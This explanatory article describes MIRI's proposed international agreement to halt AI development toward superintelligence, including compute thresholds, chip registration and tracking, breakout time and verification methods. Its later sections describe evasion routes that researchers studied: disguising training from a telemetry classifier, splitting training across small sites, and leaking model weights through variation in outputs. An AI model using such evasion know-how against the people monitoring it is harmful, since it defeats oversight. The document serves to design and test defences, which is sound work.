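# MIRI's Technical Governance Team on Verifying an AI Halt and on Breakout Time

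## The proposed halt and the meaning of breakout time

An AI halt is an internationally agreed stop to activities that advance AI towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. People could keep using existing AI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an agreement for such a halt. They argue that rival governments could verify it, mainly by finding, gathering and monitoring the specialised chips that AI development needs. The proposal borrows heavily from nuclear arms control, and a long-standing worry in that field also applies to it: a state might break the agreement and finish the forbidden work before anyone could stop it.

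MIRI is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000. It began with technical work on making advanced AI safe and turned towards policy and public communication from mid-2023, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher. Lisa Thiergart founded its Technical Governance Team in February 2024, according to MIRI, and Barnett, Scher and David Abecassis wrote its main papers on a halt. The three want a halt because they expect companies to reach ASI before anyone knows how to give it goals compatible with human survival, and they think the likely result is extinction. They also think nobody can tell beforehand which step in development would go too far. In a seminar talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher compared the situation to driving towards a cliff edge in fog.

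### Why the plan starts with chips

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training is the computation that adjusts the parameters. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. After the first long training run, developers usually do further training, called post-training, to improve particular skills. As long as no existing model is dangerous, governments can ban large training runs and leave inference alone. Once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or do much of AI research itself, governments have to control inference too, which the MIRI researchers expect to be far more invasive than controlling training.

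The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), it takes. Chips differ in speed, so the draft agreement expresses computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a widely used NVIDIA AI chip rated at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Developers at the frontier buy chips by the thousand because one H100 running at that speed would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, while a thousand would need about twelve days.

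This need for hardware makes chips the easiest input to control. Barnett and Scher point out that large numbers of chips are detectable and easy to count, and that few companies make them. Electricity use also reveals large sites. According to Scher, one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a sizeable town. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement explains that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

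Algorithms can't be controlled the way chips can, since a better training method is an idea that researchers can take with them. Algorithms matter as much as chips in the long run, because each improvement lowers the number of chips needed for a given level of ability. The MIRI plan therefore restricts some research as well as hardware, and Barnett and Scher call compute (computing power) a useful lever at present but don't guarantee that it will remain one.

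### From the Off Switch to a draft agreement

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the team's May 2025 research agenda by Barnett and Scher, lists about 400 open questions under four scenarios. In three of them, the US government leads a race to ASI, companies are left largely to themselves, or states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher reject all three as too dangerous. They favour the fourth, building an "Off Switch", which is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI work worldwide. They ask for this rather than a halt because they saw too little political will for a halt, and building the machinery would not commit anyone to using it. If governments did use it, they expect an emergency phase (if there is an emergency), then a pause of months to years, then a moratorium that could last decades.

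Two months later, the team's workshop paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) described what such machinery would contain. It listed 35 interventions in six groups and graded the technological readiness of each. "High" means there is no technological hurdle, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means no working prototype exists or important aspects remain undefined. The grades are as follows.

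| Group | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking shipments; periodic inspections and ongoing monitoring of data centres | Gathering chips into declared data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Chip manufacturing | Watching for new factories; verifiably shutting factories down | Controlling equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Checking that new chips carry built-in controls |
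| Compute monitoring | Compute thresholds; controls at the data centre | Capability thresholds; deciding which data centres need monitoring; inference-only chips | Controls built into chips; monitoring by software; monitoring consumer computers |
| Non-compute monitoring | Mandatory reporting; outside evaluations; espionage; whistleblowers | Safety and security inspections; in-house auditors | Automated auditors |
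| Limiting proliferation | Access for selected users; limits on open release of models | Security for model parameters and for algorithmic secrets | Models tied to particular hardware; models that resist further training |
| Research | Tracking researchers; instructing AI models not to assist AI research | Defining and banning dangerous research; surveillance of research | – |

Of the 35 methods, fifteen rate high for technical readiness, twelve medium and eight low. The ratings consider only technology, so espionage and tracking individual scientists score well although both would be extremely contentious politically. Methods that put people inside buildings are mostly ready. Several of the low-rated methods would have a chip or a program do the checking, which would be less intrusive for states.

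The paper also relates each intervention to three capacities that authorities might need, namely restricting training, inference and post-training. It then marks each intervention as required, possibly required or helpful for each of five governance plans. Two of the plans are the team's own. In the "Last-minute Wake-up", leaders act only after serious harm, deal with the emergency and then monitor compute worldwide. The "Chip Production Moratorium" stops the manufacture of new AI chips, which rivals can confirm from outside more easily than they can confirm what existing chips are doing. The other three plans come from elsewhere. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, proposes a treaty to prevent ASI for two decades. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* relies on hardware controls. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes deterrence by threat of sabotage.

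All five need substantial control over compute, whether through tracking chips, monitoring data centres or restricting manufacture. Most also need strong security around models and limits on their open release, since nobody can recall a model once copies are circulating. Most depend on some interventions with a low grade. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the development work has to begin well before anyone wants a halt. When the team posted *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* in July 2025, it described the ideas as "relatively nascent".

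### Who would decide, and how much training would be too much

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It contains fifteen treaty articles with a commentary on each, and they describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, sets policy and the budget and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspect sites. Its decisions require consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, checks their use and oversees research controls from day to day. The Council appoints a Director-General to lead this body for four years. In an emergency the Director-General can tighten a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days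 unless the Council approves it. Either country can veto anything the technical body does.

This arrangement reflects who leads in AI and gives each leader a strong reason to join. But the consensus rule, read literally, also lets a Council member refuse an inspection of its own territory. As a safeguard, the United States and China would each keep running independent verification with their own intelligence services, so either could detect a problem without waiting for the Council.

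The limits on training come in bands:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must report the run beforehand, with the code, the data and an estimate of its size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, training is illegal, apart from exceptions that the technical body may grant for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

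A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of which are free to download. Governments cannot stop people from running those models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications to them. Another rule forbids undeclared clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, to make it impractical to carry out a banned training run in secret.

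The Strict Threshold is low by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art that August, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25, beginning with GPT-4. MIRI deliberately set the threshold below all of these. It would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so it uses the number of training operations instead.

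They also wanted a buffer against better algorithms, but by their own figures it is thin. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the legal limit after one year, and match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP after a little over two. The threshold therefore remains an effective limit on ability only if the agreement also slows research or the technical body keeps lowering the number. Scher and colleagues themselves expect models at the limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes effect.

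### Breakout time

In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to build it. The standard example is the 2015 agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong that applies the idea to AI, says the agreement was designed to keep Iran at least one year from a bomb. That year covered only enriching the uranium, and a usable warhead would have taken longer. Limits on enrichment kept the breakout time long, and extra inspections gave other governments a better chance of noticing a breakout early.

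For AI, breakout time is how long a group takes to build ASI once it starts trying. Response time is how long others need to detect the attempt, agree that it is a breakout, and stop it. An agreement is safe against defection only if breakout time exceeds response time. Suppose, for illustration, that a breakout takes twelve months. If intelligence services need six months to notice it, and governments need four months to agree on what is happening and two more to shut the project down, there is no margin. Even with an ample margin, a breakout could still succeed because governments may choose not to act.

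In the May 2025 agenda, Barnett and Scher apply the same condition to sabotage without a treaty. States must be able to see and disrupt a rival's project faster than the rival can gain a decisive advantage. An agreement can make this easier by restricting what a cheater starts with and by letting inspectors in, and restrictions and inspections can partly substitute for each other. In the formal model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the monitoring needed to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to the time a follower needs to catch the leader. A follower six months behind needs 12.0 months in the main example but only 4.4 if it has as much compute as the leader, and deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The follower may catch up well before anyone reaches ASI, so these figures are not forecasts of breakout time as defined here.

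Article II of the draft could help governments agree more quickly that they were facing a breakout. For legal purposes, the draft defines ASI as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could establish by looking at an unfinished model. Article II therefore presumes that unauthorised development beyond the training limits aims at ASI. A government that found an illegal training run would not have to prove what the developers intended, and could act while the project was still far from its goal.

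Breakout time is harder to estimate for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and they know roughly how much a bomb requires, but no one knows how much computation or research separates present AI from ASI. *AI Breakout Time* also stresses that AI progress can accelerate, because a more capable model helps its developers build the next one. Enriching half the uranium for a bomb does not speed up the other half. Another difference is that Iran had no bomb when it signed its nuclear deal, while the world already has a large stock of AI chips. The essay therefore proposes aiming for an estimated breakout time of two to three years, in the hope that the true figure is at least one year. It measures breakout time to a point before ASI, when AI can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. The argument for a generous margin also applies when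 measuring to ASI, since an estimate this uncertain could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

In November 2025, MIRI's researchers wrote that they believed their proposal "would be technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI if implemented today". They added that advances in AI or in AI development methods could weaken the proposal, and that the political will for it did not yet exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) kept the quoted sentence unchanged in the version they published under the same title in July 2026. But the reasoning behind the thresholds is based on the algorithms of mid-2025, so the claim is best read as a judgement about that time.

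MIRI never expected governments to adopt the whole text at once. It sketches a gradual route on which the United States and China first forswear some uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between senior officials, and only later negotiate verifiable limits on training. By late 2026 the two governments had taken a step of the second kind but had not agreed to any halt. In September they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides on these plans. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

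## Finding, consolidating and tracking the chips

If the United States and China agreed to a halt, they would first need to find the world's AI chips, since inspectors can't check what a chip is doing until they know where it is. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of tracking only newly made chips, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, even if their share of the total is shrinking. They also reject voluntary registration, because each country would assume the other was holding chips back.

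### What Article V requires

Article V of the draft applies to covered chip clusters, which are sets of AI chips with more computing power or more total memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, work together on one job over a network, or are connected by links that carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than almost any home internet connection. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify.

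Each government has 120 days from the start of the agreement to find every covered cluster on its territory and bring it into a facility declared to the Coalition Technical Body. By the same deadline it must submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, connections and, where possible, serial numbers. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips stay in the register until the technical body certifies their destruction, so that nobody can write them off as scrap and repair them later.

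Owners could keep their chips. A large data centre can stay in place and in private hands once it has monitoring equipment and adequate security. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Owners could still earn money by running existing AI on the chips, so they would have less reason to hide them than if they expected confiscation. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy chips outright or offer cheap electricity to owners who come forward.

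Consolidation also helps with enforcement. Other governments can watch chips in known places more easily, and can disable them if a state breaks the agreement.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

The limit comes from a calculation of how long a training run would take. The draft assumes that developers train in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), which doubles an H100's rated 16-bit speed, and that they achieve half the theoretical maximum. The two adjustments cancel out, leaving about 9.9×10^14 FLOP per second for each chip. Therefore:

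time in seconds = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 9.9×10^14)

Sixteen chips perform about 1.6×10^16 operations per second. At that rate, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. With 10,000 chips, a developer could reach 10^24 in 1.2 days. The limit therefore makes a banned run on a single small cluster very slow, but banned runs on undeclared chips are still possible.

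With a limit of eight chips, the same run would take cheaters four years, but small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100, so even a limit of 16 would be hard to enforce. A limit of 16 would spare nearly all private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues leave open lowering the limit to eight.

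Better algorithms could force the limit down. If they keep improving threefold a year, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year, and below two after two years, to give the same protection. Authorities would then have to search for individual computers.

### The search

An appendix to the draft gives a schedule that starts with the largest clusters. The table combines that schedule with the training times from the formula and with the tools that Scher and colleagues rate as very useful to a government searching its own territory.

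| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | Most useful tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellites |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, buying or storing chips, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
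| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Mandatory reporting, buying or storing chips, sting operations, black-market monitoring |

The largest clusters are the most urgent because they could finish a banned run within hours or days. They also contain most of the world's capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Governments could therefore register most of it by dealing with five companies.

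On the first day, officials and foreign inspectors would go to the biggest sites to stop anyone from removing chips. Over the next ten days, investigators would examine sales records and interview people who build and maintain data centres. By day 100, owners would be moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into secure facilities, with international inspectors accompanying major transfers. The search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips would continue for two years.

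That schedule conflicts with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster. If negotiators kept both, an honest government could be in breach on day 121, and its rivals would struggle to tell whether it was working slowly or hiding chips. The appendix also assumes that authorities are already monitoring clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement begins. Barnett's 2026 paper *The Closing Window* recommends tracking chips now because, according to MIRI's summary, the spread of AI hardware could make later restrictions unworkable.

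Satellites can find only large sites, because small ones use too little power to stand out. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw seven megawatts, and a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A site of that size needs a substation and gives off a lot of heat, both of which satellites can detect. By the same estimate, a site with a hundred chips needs about 140 kilowatts, no more than many ordinary commercial buildings. A large secret site could hide behind a legitimate heavy user of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters and desalination plants.

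Most tools for finding small clusters depend on a government that wants to find them. If the government is hiding chips, mandatory reporting reveals little and sting operations won't happen. Foreign governments would have to rely more on power data, black-market intelligence and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers are among the few sources rated very useful to foreign governments for clusters of every size. Even a secret state programme needs technicians, and it probably bought its chips through suppliers who kept records.

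### New chips and states outside the agreement

Article VI extends tracking to chip production. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication to its installation in a declared cluster. MIRI suggests they install cameras and count components at several stages to check that the numbers match and that defective parts are actually thrown away. If inspectors cannot monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips until they can.

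This is feasible because the industry relies on TSMC and on ASML's lithography machines, which print the chips' finest features. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three factories support the process used to make most AI chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks another critical input, TSMC's advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished chip. Taiwan's political status complicates inspections at TSMC, but there is a precedent. Taiwan admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

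China is building a supply chain that bypasses several of these companies. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as NVIDIA. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh the performance of NVIDIA's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is about 1/25 of NVIDIA's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030, partly because its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines.

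But for a halt, the absolute number of chips matters more than the gap. Huawei's best chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so 1.5 million of them would equal roughly 750,000 H100s. If 1% of them disappeared on the way to declared facilities, whoever had them could complete a 10^24 run in about a day and a half. Inspectors would therefore need the same access to SMIC's factories as to TSMC's.

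The draft normally lets members sell chips to each other, but any transfer of chip-making equipment requires the Executive Council's consensus. Scher and colleagues explain that equipment gets the stricter rule because chips last only a few years, while a country could join, build factories, leave, and then produce chips for many years. The rule would let the United States keep blocking sales of ASML's machines to China after both countries had joined. Read literally, it would also let China block new equipment for American factories. The Council may also cap total chip production.

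States outside the agreement would normally get neither AI chips nor the equipment to make them, and MIRI expects their existing chips to wear out or become obsolete. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, while outsiders would face trade restrictions, sanctions and import bans on their AI services. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The remaining 18% is still millions of H100-equivalents, so MIRI considers it vital that every country with a large stock joins.

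A reader on LessWrong asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from buying up chips that had lost their legal use. MIRI replied that most chips would keep a legal use, that coalition countries would crack down on smuggling, and that few people know how to build frontier AI. These answers are reasonable, but the recent history of chip smuggling is a reason to be less confident about the crackdown.

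### How many chips could stay hidden

Aaron Scher's personal guess is that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the search, although he stresses that nobody knows. These might include chips hidden before the agreement, or gaming processors bought in bulk and modified. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were in operation. Even if 500,000 escaped, authorities would have found 97.5% of the capacity sold by then. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the search would have to find an ever larger share to keep the hidden number constant.

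The draft estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China. A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is somewhat higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips that reportedly left legitimate supply chains and the other on the number and size of resellers in China. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The median assumption is that investigators and journalists have discovered only a quarter of it.

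Smuggled chips would not necessarily stay hidden under an agreement, because reselling them is legal in China and the Chinese government could find and declare many of them. Its declaration would be hard to check, however. The top and bottom of Epoch AI's range differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the top of Scher's guess, so American officials could not use estimates of past imports to show that a Chinese register was complete.

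A recent case shows how easily records and physical stocks can diverge. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese firms, reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips by November 2025. Grunewald (2026) recounts in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that NVIDIA audited the company in late 2025 and at first could not find about 50,000 of these chips, more than a third. NVIDIA later said that it had identified substantially all of them, but only after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

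Other cases support the tools in the draft, at least in hindsight. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in a country that has only a few hundred. Customs records can expose similar mismatches. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. She published this in September 2026, long after any smuggled chips had arrived. A halt would also give inspectors access to factories and data centres that export-control officials lack, so inspectors should be better at tracking new chips, but that access would not show where earlier shipments went.

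The stock of hidden chips should shrink as chips fail, but Scher knows of no good estimate of how fast. Epoch AI notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, but that the exact figure is controversial. Even 10,000 chips, the bottom of Scher's range, could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in 1.2 days, and 500,000 could finish one in about 34 minutes. On these numbers, the search can restrict how far a secret project could go beyond the legal training limit, but it cannot guarantee that nobody exceeds it.

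### Training spread over many small sites

Satellites could detect a secret project with 10,000 chips in one building, so its organisers might divide the chips among many places. In 2026, MIRI researcher Robi Rahman found that a project could exceed every proposed training limit by distributing training over many sites, each too small to require registration, at a cost that MIRI calls unappealing but not prohibitive. The original draft already banned such networks, but inspectors who found one small site might have been unable to show that it belonged to a larger project.

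The team responded by adding the memory limit to the definition of a covered chip cluster. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), this nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale project and makes it use five times as many sites. The project would then need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who could report it. The draft offers whistleblowers protection and incentives. Challenge inspections could look for evidence connecting one suspicious site to the rest, and thorough consolidation would leave fewer spare chips.

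MIRI concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. That conclusion seems well founded for a company or a criminal group, which would have to hide from its own government as well as foreign ones. It is less certain for the United States or China, since either could veto a challenge inspection on its own territory. After a veto, detection would depend on whistleblowers and foreign intelligence services.

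## Checking what chips and researchers are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are being used for, because the same H100 can run a chatbot or help train a stronger model. Article VII of the draft therefore requires governments to accept continuous monitoring at every declared cluster. Articles VIII and IX set limits on research and provide ways to check compliance.

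### Ways to check a chip

The crudest method is to switch the chips off. Inspectors can then confirm, without learning any secrets, that the chips draw no power, but the owner loses all use of the hardware. Under Article VII, if the Coalition Technical Body cannot tell whether chips are doing prohibited work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off.

Governments could use inspectors and tamper-proof cameras almost immediately. These can confirm that nobody has moved or rewired the chips, but a chip looks the same from outside whether it is training a model or running one. Measuring power, heat and network traffic gives further clues. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, although Scher and colleagues concede that unequal treatment might look unfair and weaken the agreement.

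A more refined method limits bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between chips. When many chips train one model together, each calculates how the parameters should change, and the chips must combine these changes before the next step. In inference, little more than text goes in and out. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one training step produces about 200 gigabytes of changes in 16-bit numbers. If 128 chips each generate 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, together they produce only about one megabyte of text per second. A connection just fast enough for that text would need more than two days to carry the changes from a single training step.

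In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest connecting chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. They think this needs only minor modifications to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. The groups are also too large for the limits in the draft agreement. By the draft's formula, 128 H100s could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in 91 days without any outside connection, so authorities would need smaller groups or a second check inside each one.

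Inspectors could also audit what the chips compute. The owner would log everything the chips do, and inspectors would repeat part of it on other computers to check that the log is accurate. If the verified work accounted for nearly all the available chip time, too little would remain for a banned training run. Both governments would have to trust the computers that repeat the work, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

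The most refined option is a tamper-resistant mechanism on the chip that reports its activity or blocks prohibited work. Inspectors could then monitor chips remotely. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated in 2024 that a mechanism able to withstand a capable state that fears getting caught would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025, so they kept that estimate and added one to two years for retrofitting existing chips. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a separate secure processor attached to each chip, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years. Another idea is a chip that can only do inference. According to MIRI, the inference chips now on sale would not be enough, because a determined state might still manage to train on them.

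Harack, Trager and colleagues reached a similar view of the timing in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford. They judged that governments could not yet verify rules about data-centre computing, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. They expected faster results from equipment outside the chip, which might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy. New on-chip mechanisms might need the cooperation of companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei, and nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

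Scher is one of the Oxford report's many authors, so the two groups' agreement is not fully independent. The report's timeline also seems to conflict with MIRI's claim that its proposal would have been technically sufficient in November 2025. Both can be right only if physical access can make up for missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart argue, or if owners switch off whatever inspectors cannot check. An early halt would therefore be more intrusive or more expensive than one governments had spent years preparing.

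### Three methods from 2026

MIRI says the team presented six papers at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026. Three of them are about checking declared chips.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether inspectors could recognise training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The readings reveal nothing about the model's parameters or data. The method has a physical basis, because training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. Both run a forward calculation, but training adds a backward calculation to work out how the parameters should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward one.

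Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and built a classifier that sorted the recordings into training and other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they disguised training and improved the classifier in response. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of training that ran on several chips at once, even with new kinds of disguise. It did worst against evaders who could study its inner workings, catching between 43% and 87% of the training they disguised in new ways.

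These results come from machines with at most eight chips, while frontier developers use thousands. The classifier also mistook about 3% of permitted work for training. If that rate held at a site with 100,000 chips, about 3,000 would be under suspicion at any moment, and inspectors would need a second test before accusing anyone. Most importantly, an owner who controls the machines could falsify the readings, so the method depends on tamper-resistant hardware that nobody has finished developing.

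*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a gateway device on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors don't have to trust the owner's chips. The device computes a hash of the data passing through, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data but does not reveal the content. Inspectors receive only the hashes, but they can later challenge the owner to produce the original data in a secure facility. A computer there checks that the data matches the hash and that the declared work explains the data. Optical splitters inside the device copy the signals, so each side can watch the other's equipment without interfering.

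The design should scale to 100,000 chips or more. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but they had not built one when they published. The gateway cannot stop secret work inside the cluster, although it makes the results hard to get out. The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers, which vary slightly in ways that inspectors cannot fully check. In the worst case, the owner of 200,000 chips could use this variation to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

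Reproducing the answers exactly would close most of that leak. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Auditors who repeat AI work have therefore had to accept approximate matches. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that the differences almost always have fixed causes. If the owner records the type of chip, the model's parameters, the software, how the work is divided among chips, and how many requests the chips process together, an inspector can reproduce every bit. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates four types of NVIDIA chip on an ordinary processor. In tests on a small language model, its results matched those of the real chips exactly.

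Inspectors would need to repeat only a sample of the work. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives inspectors a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. This method could catch even a single banned training run. The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.4×10^27 FLOP a day, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would use only 0.07% of one day's capacity. If inspectors checked 3,200 records of equal size from across all those chips every day, they would have about a 90% chance of catching the run. Spreading it over several days would not help the cheater, because the inspectors would check more records in that time.

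Cankaya tested only inference, and only on NVIDIA chips. Training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order more often than inference software does, although developers can choose routines that don't. The imitation program does not yet cover the type of model most frontier developers use, in which only some parameters are active at a time.

### Why research needs limits too

Better methods make each legal training run worth more, perhaps faster than the draft assumes. Scher and colleagues used a threefold gain in efficiency each year, but Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about sixfold. The two rates lead to very different results after three years:

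| Size of training run | Worth after three years at threefold | Worth after three years at sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (Strict Threshold) | 2.7×10^25 FLOP | 2.2×10^26 FLOP |
| 10^22 FLOP (Monitored Threshold) | 2.7×10^23 FLOP | 2.2×10^24 FLOP |

At the threefold rate, the largest legal run would produce a model as capable as one trained today with 27 times the computation. At the sixfold rate, the multiple would be 216, and even a run small enough to need no approval would produce a more capable model than the ban originally allowed.

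Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so few chips that controlling them would achieve little.

Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips, and ways to manufacture them. The technical body would allow some of this work under monitoring and prohibit the rest. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

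Chip controls alone would not stop the research. In 2025 Barnett studied the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About two-thirds of the innovations took less computing power than 16 H100s, the most that anyone may own without declaring them, and about half took less than eight. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers clusters of eight H100s effectively undetectable. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

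The draft uses this need for large experiments against cheaters. When inspectors review a run above 10^22 FLOP, they check that it uses only techniques on an approved list, because an unlisted technique would be evidence of restricted research. The rule would keep secret projects from testing their ideas on the world's largest clusters, but those projects could still use hidden chips. If Scher's guess about the number of hidden chips is right, a project with even a small share of them could run substantial tests.

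### Checking on researchers

Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones. They would also track where these researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A company that had stopped developing frontier models but still sold access to old ones might have auditors from both countries in its offices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant.

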